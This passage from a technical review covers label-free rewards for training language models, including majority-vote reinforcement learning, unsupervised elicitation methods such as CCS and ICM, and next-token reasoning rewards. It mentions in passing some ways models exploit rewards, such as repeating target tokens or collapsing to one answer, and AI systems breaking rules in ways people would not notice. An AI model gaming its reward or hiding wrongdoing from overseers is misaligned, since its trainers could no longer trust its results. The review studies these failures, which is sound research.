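R is the size of the misdirected part relative to the correct update, B is the number of questions, and ε is the share with wrong votes. The typical sizes of the errors and correct gradients are s_e and s_g. The terms ρ_e and ρ_g measure how closely the errors and the correct gradients, respectively, point the same way across questions, with zero meaning no shared direction.

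Suppose 30% of votes are wrong, errors are as large as correct gradients, and ρ_g is 0.022, about what Wilson and colleagues measured for one model. If the errors share no direction, they increasingly cancel out as the batch grows, so R falls from 0.21 with 256 questions to 0.06 with 4,096. If the errors are as closely aligned with each other as the correct gradients are, R never falls below 0.30 at any batch size.

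Wilson and colleagues tested this by corrupting correct rewards. They measured the cosine between the update from the corrupted rewards and the update from the correct ones, after adjusting for sampling noise. A cosine of 1 means the updates point in the same direction, 0 means their directions are unrelated, and −1 means they are opposite.

| Reward for Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Share of responses with the wrong reward | Cosine with the correct update |
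|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Random errors | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Errors that favour short answers | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| Errors that favour short answers | 31.4% | −0.13 |

The type of error mattered far more than the number of errors. At the start of training, majority votes and true answers gave almost the same update direction in all five Qwen and Llama models tested. Self-certainty matched the true-answer direction less closely, because it favours a particular kind of response on every question. After adjusting for length, its cosine similarity to that direction was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen models but only 0.76 to 0.79 for the Llama models.

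These results explain early gains more convincingly than they support long training on majority votes. The runs used one model and lasted only 26 steps. By step 20, training on majority votes had raised the accuracy of the model's voted answers on MATH-500 from 74.7% to 77.2%, while training on true answers had raised it to 84.5%. Errors from different steps also partly shared a direction, so they accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would have.

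A good start doesn't guarantee stability either. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, one of the five models, got worse when Rahman and colleagues trained it on majority votes. Answering 0 to everything is an extreme case of an error shared across questions. A larger batch wouldn't cancel it out, because every question would reinforce it.

### Can the vote be repaired?

Many proposed repairs try to make each vote more accurate. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that these repairs treat wrong votes as a constant problem, when the votes can get worse during training. If the correct answer stops appearing in the samples, no method of counting votes can recover it.

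Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, try to keep alternative answers available. Their method, EVOL-RL, gives a bonus to responses whose reasoning differs from the others. Software converts the reasoning into numerical representations and measures how similar they are:

novelty = 1 − ½ × (average similarity within the group + highest similarity to any response)

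The group is either the responses that gave the majority answer or those that gave another valid answer. After rescaling novelty to run from 0 to 1 within each group, the rewards are

- majority answer: 0.5 + 0.5 × novelty
- other valid answer: −1 + 0.5 × novelty

A response without a valid answer gets −1. EVOL-RL also adds a term that discourages the policy from concentrating probability on a few next tokens, and allows larger increases in the probability of rare responses that earn high rewards.

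The novelty bonus can't overturn a wrong vote. If 12 wins the vote but 15 is correct, even the most original solution that reaches 15 gets −0.5, while the least original one that reaches 12 gets 0.5. The bonus can only slow the loss of the correct answer while the model learns from other questions, which may eventually change the vote.

*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) instead changes where the labels come from. One version asks each question in two forms, such as the original and a paraphrase. The majority answer to each form becomes the pseudo-label for the other, so the policy earns a reward only for answers that agree across the two wordings. Another version takes the votes from a teacher, a copy of the policy that changes more slowly. A third combines the two.

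Zhou and colleagues compared EVOL-RL with majority voting and Co-Reward, a method that also uses rephrased questions. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on questions from MATH-500, using the same number of samples and training settings for each method. The table gives the accuracy of single answers and the share of problems for which at least one of 16 answers was correct.

| Method | AIME 2024, single answer | AIME 2024, any of 16 | AIME 2025, single answer | AIME 2025, any of 16 |
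|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 10.0% | 32.4% | 5.5% | 30.0% |
| Majority vote | 10.0% | 28.0% | 7.2% | 29.9% |
| Co-Reward | 13.6% | 25.9% | 10.5% | 30.3% |
| EVOL-RL | 19.0% | 43.2% | 16.1% | 41.9% |

On AIME 2024, voting and Co-Reward reduced the share of problems the model could solve in 16 attempts, which suggests they had removed some correct alternatives. EVOL-RL increased that share. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, but EVOL-RL also did better than voting on larger benchmarks.

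It's less clear that the novelty bonus is responsible. When Zhou and colleagues trained on AIME 2024 and tested on AIME 2025, the full method scored 17.1% for single answers. Removing the novelty bonus lowered this only to 15.9%, while removing the term that keeps next-token choices varied lowered it to 6.6%. After training on MATH-500, removing the novelty bonus had the larger effect, lowering the score from 16.1% to 11.1%, while removing the other term lowered it to 14.7%. Keeping responses varied seems to help, but the best way to do it depends on the training data.

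Zhang and colleagues report stable training and better average results than other label-free rewards. With Qwen3-8B-Base, training on rephrased questions raised accuracy on GSM8K to 93.7%, compared with 89.8% for training with ordinary voting and 87.3% for training with true answers. But on the much harder AIME 2024, accuracy was 15.1% with rephrased questions, 15.8% with voting and 17.2% with true answers. The benefit may therefore be largest on problems the model can already solve fairly often.

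Rewarding agreement across rephrased questions removes mistakes that depend on the wording, but not mistakes the model makes however the question is phrased. A policy that always answers 0 would also earn the full reward, since its answers would always agree. The method might make it harder for the policy to discover this strategy, but wouldn't penalize the strategy once learned.

A slowly changing teacher could delay the same failure, because the policy wouldn't immediately train on its own new habit. But labels from an older model can be less useful for training, even when they're about as accurate. Wilson and colleagues compared votes from the current policy with votes from the frozen original model. The current policy's votes were 35% accurate and the frozen model's were 33%, but the current votes produced 98% of the useful part of the update and the frozen model's only 63%. A teacher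 that changes gradually should lose less of the update than a frozen one, though its votes will also reflect the policy's bad habits sooner.

Another repair is to change how votes are counted. *CoRE: Consensus Rewards via Equilibrium for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Mehrish, 2026) looks for a group of responses with similar reasoning as well as similar answers, and gives confident responses more influence. (It is unrelated to the CoRe method for video.) The method can choose a correct minority answer over a more common wrong one. Across 42 combinations of models and benchmarks, it improved on the untrained models by an average of 21.7 points, compared with 20.4 for ordinary voting. It reached voting's final accuracy in 54% to 70% fewer steps, which may be more useful than the small difference in accuracy.

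All these repairs still depend on the policy's own outputs. A convincing test of whether they prevent collapse would train several model families well beyond 1,000 steps and track their accuracy on held-out questions.

### Using collapse to choose a model

He et al. suggest that the time a model takes to collapse could help developers choose which model to train. They define the Model Collapse Step as the first step of majority-vote training at which reward accuracy falls below 1%. Reward accuracy is the share of responses that receive the same reward from the vote as they would from the true answer. TTRL's results showed that reward accuracy can be high early in training even if many votes are wrong. It approaches zero when almost all the samples agree on wrong answers.

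Among seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families, those that collapsed later tended to gain more on AIME 2024 from ordinary training on true answers. The timing of collapse, measured by the Model Collapse Step, predicted these gains better than the gap between a model's accuracy on single answers and the share of problems it solved in 256 attempts. This makes some sense, since a model whose most frequent answers are usually right should both resist collapse and learn well from true answers.

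The test also takes relatively little compute. The collapse runs for all seven models took 662 steps in total and generated about 1.2 billion tokens, compared with 6.7 billion for one pass of training each model on true answers. He and colleagues chose settings that speed up collapse, and found that the models' ranking stayed fairly stable across different settings.

But the correlation comes from only seven models. Three collapsed after 14 to 22 steps and the other four after 112 to 195, so it could mostly reflect a difference between two groups. A more useful test would be whether the measure can rank similar models that a developer might choose between. In other runs, Qwen3-1.7B lasted much longer than Qwen3-4B, so a later collapse doesn't necessarily mean a more capable model.

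He and colleagues say that the measure needs no true answers, but their definition of reward accuracy requires them. A developer would therefore need known answers to at least a sample of the training questions. The developer might instead use a signal that needs no answers, such as the step at which nearly all samples agree, but a model can also reach agreement by learning the right answers. This happened on many questions in the 32-problem runs, so agreement alone would make some successful training look like collapse.

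## Can preference labels be recovered from what a pretrained model already knows?

A language model learns to predict enormous amounts of human writing before it is trained as an assistant. That writing presumably includes reviews, advice and arguments about how people should behave. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) argues that the model has therefore already learned concepts such as truthfulness and helpfulness. If so, developers only need to elicit these concepts, meaning get the model to apply them, rather than teach them with human labels.

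Confidence and voting rewards score a policy's answers one question at a time. Elicitation methods instead look for a pattern across hundreds or thousands of questions, such as a set of labels that all seem to follow the same rule. Developers can then fit an ordinary reward model to those labels. Elicitation has worked well for concepts that are prominent in the pretrained model, but it can pick up a different prominent concept by mistake.

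### Looking for truth in the activations

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find out what a model knows without relying on what it says. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), reads the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text:

1. Turn each question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
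2. Record the model's activations for both. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from the "Yes" statements and the average "No" activation from the others, so that the last word isn't the main difference between them.
3. Train a probe, a very small model, to turn each activation into a probability that the statement is true.

The probe's training uses no labels. It minimises this loss, averaged over the questions:

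loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the second term penalises uncertain outputs. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.05.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly, with an adjustment to make them choose each answer equally often, gave 67.2%. A probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%. The CCS loss doesn't determine which side of the probe means "true", so Burns and colleagues chose whichever side gave the higher accuracy.

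Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to try to mislead the model. The accuracy of one model's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the CCS probe's accuracy stayed above 82%. They note that correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the model's answers may have got worse just because the prompt was unusual. The gap is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that the probe found knowledge the model wasn't reporting.

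### Truth isn't the only consistent feature

CCS assumes that few features other than truth are consistent in this way. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that any yes-or-no property of a question can be consistent in the same way. For example, let h be 1 if the question has an even number of letters and 0 otherwise. A probe that sets p(yes) = h and p(no) = 1 − h makes both terms of the loss zero, although h has nothing to do with which answer is true.

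The proof shows only that such probes can exist, not that training will find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore added distracting features to film reviews that the probes were supposed to classify as positive or negative. When they ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed" at random, accuracy fell to chance, 50%. Many of the CCS probes had learned to detect the added word perfectly.

In a more realistic version, the prompt described Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and gave her opinion of each review. Her opinions were random, but the probes predicted them instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues admit that the probes may have detected only whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matched the one at the end of the prompt, rather than representing Alice's beliefs.

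Farquhar and colleagues doubt one possible defence, that only a few features in a model resemble truth in this way, so researchers could list them and pick out the right one. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet, and each of those sets of beliefs is roughly consistent. Adding more rules of logic wouldn't necessarily exclude them.

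### Finding labels that predict each other

Wen and colleagues add a different requirement. If a model sees 100 pairs of answers whose labels all follow helpfulness, it can probably predict the label of the next pair. If the labels are random, it can't. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), uses this to score a set of labels that nobody has checked:

score = α × Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled items) − Σᵢ Σⱼ c(i, j)

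Here xᵢ is an item, such as the claim that answer A is more helpful than answer B, and yᵢ is its label, True or False. The first sum, called mutual predictability, is higher when the pretrained model can predict each label from the rest. The function c(i, j) equals 1 if the labels of items i and j contradict each other and 0 otherwise, and the double sum counts each contradictory pair twice. The constant α sets the balance between the two sums.

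A small example shows why the second part matters. Suppose the items are these claims:

1. Answer A is better than answer B.
2. Answer B is better than answer A.
3. Answer C is better than answer D.

A model that has seen "True" twice will tend to expect it again, so giving every item the same label makes the labels easy to predict. With invented but plausible probabilities, and α = 1, the scores are:

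| Labels | Probability of each label, given the other two | Mutual predictability | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, True, True | 0.9 | −0.32 | 2 | −2.32 |
| True, False, True | 0.7 | −1.07 | 0 | −1.07 |

Without the penalty, the uninformative labels would win. With it, they lose, because claims 1 and 2 can't both be true.

In their experiments, Wen and colleagues started with α at 50 and sometimes lowered it to 20 or 30. At 50, the scores in this example would be −17.8 and −53.5, so the penalty would be far too small to change the result. They did find that the penalty alone left many contradictions, and their search therefore also tries to repair contradictions directly:

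1. Give random labels to a few items, typically eight, and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick another item, which may already have a label. Unlabelled items with a logical connection to labelled ones are much more likely to be picked.
3. Give it the label that the model finds most probable in light of all the others.
4. If this creates a contradiction, try every consistent combination of labels for the two items and choose the one with the best score.
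5. Keep the change if it improves the overall score. If it doesn't, sometimes keep it anyway, with a probability of e^(Δ/T), where Δ is the change in score.

The temperature T falls during the search. A change that lowers the score by 2 has an 82% chance of being accepted when T is 10 and a 14% chance when T is 1. Accepting some bad changes early helps the search recover from poor starting labels. In one test, the search still worked fairly well when all the starting labels were wrong.

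ICM also avoids one weakness of CCS, which separates true statements from false ones without identifying which group is which. ICM's labels are the ordinary words "True" and "False", so the pretrained model's understanding of those words helps determine which label each group gets.

### What the labels captured

Wen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 models on ICM's labels and compared them with models trained on labels from people or benchmarks. One task was to check solutions to school maths problems from GSM8K. Another used TruthfulQA, whose questions often draw answers based on popular misconceptions. A third used Alpaca, a dataset in which people chose the more helpful and harmless of two answers.

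| Task | ICM | Benchmark's or people's labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking GSM8K solutions | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
| Choosing the better Alpaca answer | 68.0% | 65.5% | 53.0% |

The Alpaca result is the most relevant to preference labels. Each human training label came from one person, while the test used the majority choice of four people. ICM therefore predicted the majority choice slightly better than training on individual people's choices did. Without the rule against contradictions, the search almost always gave every Alpaca item the same label.

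The researchers also tested a task on which models do much better than people. The model had to guess which of two blog posts was written by a man, when the other was by a woman. ICM was right 80% of the time, about the same as with the true labels, while the five people they hired were right 60% of the time. Labels from these people would have taught the model to do worse than it could.

ICM did no better than chance at recovering a preference that the researchers had invented. They built pairs of poems in which the one that mentioned the sun always counted as better, but told the model only to judge which poem was better. Nothing in the pretraining text would make mentioning the sun a mark of quality, so searching for coherent labels could not reveal this preference.

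### An assistant trained without human preference labels

Wen and colleagues then used ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. They started with 5,000 pairs of answers, each with the claim that one answer was "more helpful, harmless, and honest" than the other. ICM's ordinary search puts every labelled item into one prompt, which doesn't work for long conversations. They therefore divided the data into parts, fine-tuned a model on all but one part, used it to relabel the remaining part, and repeated this for each part.

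They fitted one reward model to the resulting labels and another to Anthropic's production-grade human labels. They then used each model to train an assistant for 250,000 episodes on a mixture of maths, coding and instruction-following tasks. On average, the two assistants scored about the same. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety but worse on maths and coding. It also reached a given level on chat about 2.5 times as quickly.

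Another reward model, a production one based on Claude 4 Opus, scored the assistants' answers to RewardBench's prompts. The comparison is therefore less independent than one judged by people, because two Claude-based reward models could share preferences that users don't have. Still, if ICM had recovered something unrelated to helpfulness, the assistant would probably have scored much worse.

On RewardBench, ICM's reward model slightly beat the human-supervised one when both were based on the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku and trained on 5,000 pairs. With Claude 4 Sonnet, the human labels worked better on average. On two difficult parts of the test, most of the reward models were close to chance, but the Sonnet one trained on 5,000 human labels was right 66% of the time. The stronger model seems to have learned something from the human labels that ICM didn't elicit.

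ICM did much better than human labels when those labels were scarce. Its reward model trained on 5,000 unlabelled pairs beat one trained on 512 human labels by 6 percentage points with Sonnet and about 15 with Haiku. That is useful in fields where an expert may take hours to judge each answer. People still chose the goal and wrote the rule about contradictions. Wen and colleagues say people would also have to check that the model interpreted the goal as intended.

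### How much of this comes from the search?

Simpler methods achieve much of the same improvement. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues gave Llama models a few examples with random labels before each question. This closed 53% to 93% of the gap between asking the model directly and showing it many correctly labelled examples. Even with random labels, the examples presumably clarified the task and the expected form of the answer.

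They then tried bootstrapping, which uses the model's predictions from one round as the examples for the next, and also removed contradictions. This closed 83% to 100% of the gap without ICM's search. It was also much faster, labelling 1,000 items in about 40 minutes. ICM took hours to label 256 because it has to recalculate the probability of every existing label whenever it tests a change.

Shrivastava and colleagues couldn't reproduce some of ICM's results with the official code. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search finished. On the blog posts, it peaked at around 65% and fell to about 60%. They confirmed their settings with Wen and colleagues, and say other researchers had similar problems. A developer without the correct labels wouldn't know when to stop the search.

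The original comparison also had flaws. For TruthfulQA, the contradiction rule leaked information from the answer key, because it grouped answers by whether the benchmark marked them the same way. For example, one question asks for the biggest city in Europe that isn't the seat of a national government, and the suggested answers include London, Rome and Moscow. Given that all three must have the same label, the software can infer that all three are wrong, since they can't all be the biggest.

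On the blog posts, Shrivastava and colleagues got about 75% by asking the model directly, compared with about 65% in the original paper. The model is better than people at this task, but drawing out that ability may take much less effort than the original result suggested.

The case for human labels is stronger with a larger training set. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the set from about 2,000 items to about 30,000, training on the correct labels improved accuracy by around 10 points. The simple label-free methods mostly gained less or nothing, and some fell to 50% or 55% accuracy. This test didn't include ICM. A plausible explanation is that a few thousand labels mostly show a model which of its existing abilities to use, while tens of thousands can teach it something new.

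### Why coherence might lead to correct labels

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why these methods work. It defines the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of their joint probability, which is the probability of one answer times the probability of a second given the first, and so on. A coherent set is easy to compress because a few answers make the rest predictable. Preferring coherent sets guards against rules so complicated that they fit the known answers by accident.

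Their theory applies when people have labelled N of the answers. It estimates performance on new questions by taking the accuracy on those N answers and subtracting a penalty:

penalty = √[(2L + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N]

L is the number of bits needed to describe the set of answers using the pretrained model's predictions, and δ is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails. If L is 100 bits and δ is 0.05, the penalty is 32 percentage points with 1,000 labels and 10 points with 10,000. When the model's predictions are closer to the true answers, describing those answers takes fewer bits, so the guarantee is stronger.

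This fits the experiments, because mathematical correctness follows patterns that a pretrained model predicts well, while a secret preference for the sun does not. But the guarantee gets weaker as N falls and disappears when there are no labels, the case that makes ICM attractive. Qiu and colleagues offer only a conjecture about when coherence alone would be enough. ICM also optimises a slightly different quantity, since it predicts each label from all the others.

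The theory also does not show that what a pretrained model has learned is correct. If most of its training text repeats the same mistake, that mistake will be easy to predict and consistent with related mistakes.

### Moral judgements

Moral judgements are harder to verify than arithmetic. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applied ICM to moral judgements using four open models. On about 2,000 everyday cases sampled from Norm Bank, a large collection of crowdsourced moral judgements, ICM's labels matched the human ones at least 81% of the time for every model. Training on ICM's labels worked about as well as training on human labels.

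Results varied more on ETHICS, a benchmark based on several moral theories. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy rose from 65% to 86% on commonsense morality and from about 58% to 80% on questions of duty and justice. It rose only from 52% to 60% on utilitarian questions, where the model must pick the more pleasant of two situations.

These scores measure agreement with particular groups of people. The annotators for ETHICS were English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain, and the dataset excludes cases on which they didn't mostly agree. A high score is good evidence that the model learned what such people usually think about fairly clear cases. It gives little evidence about cases that divide them, or about people elsewhere.

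Alizadeh and colleagues also tested whether models affirmed human rights equally for 213 social groups. ICM made errors on 4.1% of statements, compared with about 12% for pretrained models and 10% for chat models. All of them did better when the statements said that a group "should have" a right instead of "has" it. Some of the apparent bias may therefore accurately reflect the fact that many people don't enjoy their rights in practice.

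Finally, the researchers trained a reward model on Norm Bank without human labels. They used ICM to label 4,000 items, trained a first reward model on those labels, and used it to label the remaining items, roughly 195,000. The final reward model agreed with people on 71% to 75% of held-out cases, slightly less than the human-supervised one. Yet a policy trained with it won 71.7% of comparisons with a policy trained with the human-supervised model. Such a large win is hard to attribute to better moral judgement, since the reward model was no better at predicting people's judgements.

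### Three ways to make elicitation fail

Most tests of elicitation use datasets with equal numbers of right and wrong answers and no strong distractions. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, built datasets without these advantages. They tested CCS, several other probes, and bootstrapping, which they used as a stand-in for ICM because it takes less compute. They didn't run ICM itself, so its results could differ, although bootstrapping produced labels of similar accuracy in their earlier work.

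One set of tests added features that might be more prominent than the truth. In a maths task with two candidate solutions, the prompt included a statement that a professor had given one of the answers, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Adding extra punctuation to one solution had less effect, and changing its tense had very little. The risk therefore seems to depend on how prominent the feature is to the model, with an expert's opinion being highly prominent.

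Political statements caused a more serious problem. Even when the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, nearly every method produced labels that matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. The exceptions were combinations of many probes.

Another set of tests used unbalanced data. People trying to detect malicious computer commands usually have many safe examples and few or no malicious ones. Canavan and colleagues measured how often each method ranked a malicious sequence of commands as more suspicious than a safe one, where guessing would give 50%. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, none of the methods that learned from them exceeded 75%. A probe trained on labelled examples from a much easier task, comparing the sizes of numbers, reached 87% with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 67% with an 8-billion-parameter one.

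Imbalance didn't always do harm. In mathematics, CCS worked at least as well when every training solution was wrong, but worse when every one was right. This surprised Canavan and colleagues, and it suggests that developers can't easily predict which imbalances will cause trouble.

The last test mixed maths problems with political questions that have no objectively correct answer, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. Ideally, a method would be confident about the maths and uncertain about the politics, but every method was too confident about the politics. According to *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), the team's shorter account of the work, bootstrapping ended up labelling all the politically liberal answers as correct.

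The mixture is unrealistic, and some probes failed because they learned to tell mathematics from politics. The bootstrapping result is more worrying for preference training, because a reward model fitted to those labels would reward one side of a political argument as if it were the correct answer to a mathematics problem.

### Whose values does the model recover?

The values recovered from a pretrained model are regularities that a particular model learned from a particular collection of text, not the values of humanity in general. People who write a lot online probably influence them more than people who don't, and they don't reflect changes in people's preferences after the text was collected.

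A reward model's preferences also depend on which pretrained model it is built on. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They compared the scores these models gave to one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement and independence, such as "success" and "freedom", while Gemma-based models favoured words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends".

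The difference was moderate, since even for Llama, more of the ten highest-scoring words were about relationships than achievement. But it appeared when the same developer had used the same preference data for both kinds of model, and Christian and colleagues traced it to the probabilities the original pretrained models gave these words. When they trained their own reward models on identical data, the difference was surprisingly durable.

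These reward models kept the leanings of their pretrained models even though they had all learned from preference data. ICM has no such data to counteract those leanings. A developer who replaces human labels with elicited ones therefore settles some questions of value by choosing a pretrained model, probably without having considered those questions.

Wen and colleagues suggest combining ICM with written principles like those in Constitutional AI, so that the method labels which answer follows a principle better instead of which is better in general. This would probably fix the problem with the poems, since "prefer poems about the sun" is easy to follow. It would help less with a principle such as "be fair", where the model's interpretation determines most of the labels. The test with political statements also shows that a method can produce labels that don't reflect the specified concept.

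### How could anyone notice the wrong concept?

A high coherence score is weak evidence that the search found the intended labels. Labels that follow a professor's opinions, a political ideology or a common misconception can also predict each other very well and contain no contradictions. Repeating the search from different starting labels might reveal several coherent answers, but if one concept is much more prominent than the others, every run may find it.

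The most direct check is to have people label a small random sample. If the recovered concept differs from the intended one on 10% of items, a sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one such item. If they differ on only 1%, the chance is 26%, and a developer would need about 300 labels to raise it to 95%. People would also have to distinguish disagreements caused by the wrong concept from ordinary mistakes.

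A deliberately chosen sample should work better. Farquhar and colleagues' experiments with Alice suggest a general test, in which a developer varies a feature that might be replacing the intended concept independently of that concept and sees which one the labels follow. For helpfulness, the developer could compare a short correct answer with a long wrong one, or honest criticism with flattery. A few dozen such pairs could reveal more than thousands of typical ones, but only about the features somebody thought to test.

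Neither check is possible when people can't judge the answers at all, the situation that motivates much of this research. Canavan and colleagues give the example of using elicitation to detect AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice. The method might work on every case that people can check and fail on the others, without anyone noticing until the harm was done. The researchers tried to reduce this risk by combining unlabelled hard cases with labelled easy ones, and by pooling many different probes. Both sometimes helped, but neither was reliable across their tests.

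## Can unlabelled text or automatic checks supply the reward?

Rewards based on a model's own confidence, agreement or coherence can't correct a mistake that the model makes consistently, but evidence from outside the model sometimes can. A page of text records what its author wrote next, running a program shows what it does, and a proof checker can reject a faulty proof. None of this evidence requires anyone to label the model's answers.

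Rewards from unlabelled text or automatic checks have improved reasoning in several experiments, and the most reliable checks stay accurate as the policy improves. But these rewards measure only whether a model predicts text or passes a test, which is part of what people want from it. Two related methods can also score open-ended answers, but both rely on human judgement at some point.

### Rewarding reasoning that predicts text

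In ordinary pretraining, a model learns to predict each token of a text from the ones before it. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) had a model reason before each prediction and trained it with reinforcement learning. The model wrote eight responses to each excerpt, and each response received a reward of 1 if its prediction matched the real continuation and 0 if it didn't.

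*Reinforcement Pre-Training* trained a 14-billion-parameter model that could already reason on competition maths problems and their solutions, skipping tokens that were easy to predict. On the hardest tokens in held-out problems, the original model predicted correctly 20.4% of the time without reasoning and 1.4% when it reasoned first. After training, it reached 23.8% with reasoning. Much of the rise from 1.4% probably came from learning how to do an unfamiliar task, so the gain of about 3 points over the original model's score without reasoning is a fairer measure.

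Accuracy also rose from 68.9% to 71.1% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and from 36.1% to 39.0% on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. Dong and colleagues note that they used mostly mathematical text and didn't try starting from an ordinary base model.

Exact matching gives no credit to reasoning that points in the right direction but ends in a wrong prediction. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, instead reward reasoning for making the real next token more probable:

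reward = log p(next token | text so far, reasoning) − log p̄(next token | text so far)

Here p is the current model's probability after reasoning, and p̄ is the probability from a slowly updated copy of the model that doesn't reason. Averaged over real text, this reward equals how much the reasoning reduces prediction error, so it is often called information gain.

For example, suppose a physics text says that a force "decreases with distance" and the next word is "squared". The copy gives that word a probability of 0.20, and the model tries three lines of reasoning (these probabilities are invented):

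| Reasoning | Probability of "squared" | Reward | Weight in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls Coulomb's law | 0.60 | 1.10 | +1.79 |
| Repeats the sentence | 0.20 | 0 | +0.14 |
| Assumes a simple proportion | 0.05 | −1.39 | −1.94 |

The algorithm calculates the weights by subtracting the group's mean reward from each attempt's reward and multiplying the result by G/(G − 1), where G is the number of attempts, here three. The attempt that repeats the sentence gets a small positive weight because the attempts did slightly worse on average than no reasoning.

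In the formulas Hatamizadeh and colleagues published, the copy can't affect training, although they say that updating it slowly helps to prevent reward hacking. Every attempt on the same text has the same p̄, so it cancels out when the algorithm subtracts the mean reward. If the copy had given "squared" a probability of 0.01, all three rewards would be higher by 3.0 and the weights would stay the same.

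An earlier method rewarded helpful reasoning, but models could exploit it by repeating the target token in their reasoning. Dong and colleagues chose exact matching partly for this reason. RLP's reward is similar to the earlier method's, so models may be able to exploit it in the same way.

### How much of the improvement lasts?

After pretraining, developers normally train models further on worked solutions and checked answers. Hatamizadeh and colleagues therefore compared models before and after this post-training, using the average score on a set of maths and science benchmarks.

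| Model | Before post-training, without RLP | Before, with RLP | After post-training, without RLP | After, with RLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 30.3% | 36.0% | 39.3% | 42.5% |
| Nemotron-Nano-12B | 42.8% | 61.3% | 65.3% | 68.1% |

The researchers describe the gains as compounding, but RLP's lead shrank after post-training, from 18.5 points to 2.8 for the larger model and from 5.7 to 3.2 for the smaller one. Post-training therefore seems to teach much of what the larger model learned from RLP. RLP's remaining lead in science also depends on how the researchers sampled the answers. When the models always chose the most probable token, the one with RLP scored 64.5% and the one without it scored 58.9%. Averaged over four random samples, the scores were 64.8% with RLP and 66.9% without it.

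The best evidence for RLP is a comparison at equal compute. The 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 43.4% after RLP on 170 million tokens, compared with 38.0% after ordinary pretraining on 6 billion tokens from the same dataset. Training with RLP on academic papers also raised the average, from 34.2% to 41.7%, so RLP doesn't need a collection of exercises.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues also tested Dong and colleagues' exact-match reward on the small Qwen model, an ordinary base model, which fills one of the gaps in the original study. The method scored 47.5% in maths, up from 36.0%, when it could reward many tokens in each document. On another dataset, where it could reward only as many tokens as RLP did, it scored 36.7%, compared with 46.0% for RLP. The team was testing a rival to its own method, so an independent replication would be more convincing.

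### Recovering the question from the answer

One way to check a translation is to translate it back and compare the result with the original. Researchers have long used this as a training signal, but it is hard to apply to other tasks. For example, if a question asks how many balls are in a box with 3 red balls and 5 blue ones, nobody can reconstruct the question from the answer, 8.

She, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *DuPO*, get around this by hiding only part of the question:

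1. The model sees the whole problem and answers 8.
2. Software hides one of the numbers, such as the 5.
3. The model works out the hidden number from its answer and the rest of the problem.
4. The original answer earns a reward if the recovered number is correct.

If the model had answered 9, it would have recovered 6 and earned nothing. For tasks where a reconstruction can be partly right, the reward is proportional to

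e^(−λ × d)

where d is the difference between the hidden part and the reconstruction, and λ sets how heavily differences count. In translation, d can be based on how many words and phrases the two texts share.

The method tests whether two of the model's calculations agree, so it can reward a mistake that the model makes in both directions. Suppose a shop takes 25% off an £80 shirt. The correct price is £60, but a model might subtract £25 and answer £55. If it then works backwards by adding £25, it recovers the £80 and earns the full reward. The method can also give a good answer too little reward. She et al. give the example of a correct German translation of "quick" that is translated back as "fast".

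DuPO nevertheless produced substantial gains. It raised a 7-billion-parameter translation model's score on COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, from 87.0 to 89.1 across 756 translation directions. Human experts rated the trained model about as highly as GPT-4o, but they didn't rate the same model before training, so only automatic measures show how much it improved. In mathematics, DuPO raised accuracy by an average of 6.4 points on four difficult benchmarks.

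People had still written the maths questions, which came from public datasets. For translation, She and colleagues also collected 7,000 existing translations from the development set of the Flores benchmark, and they used its test set for the automatic scores.

### Tasks with answers that are easy to check

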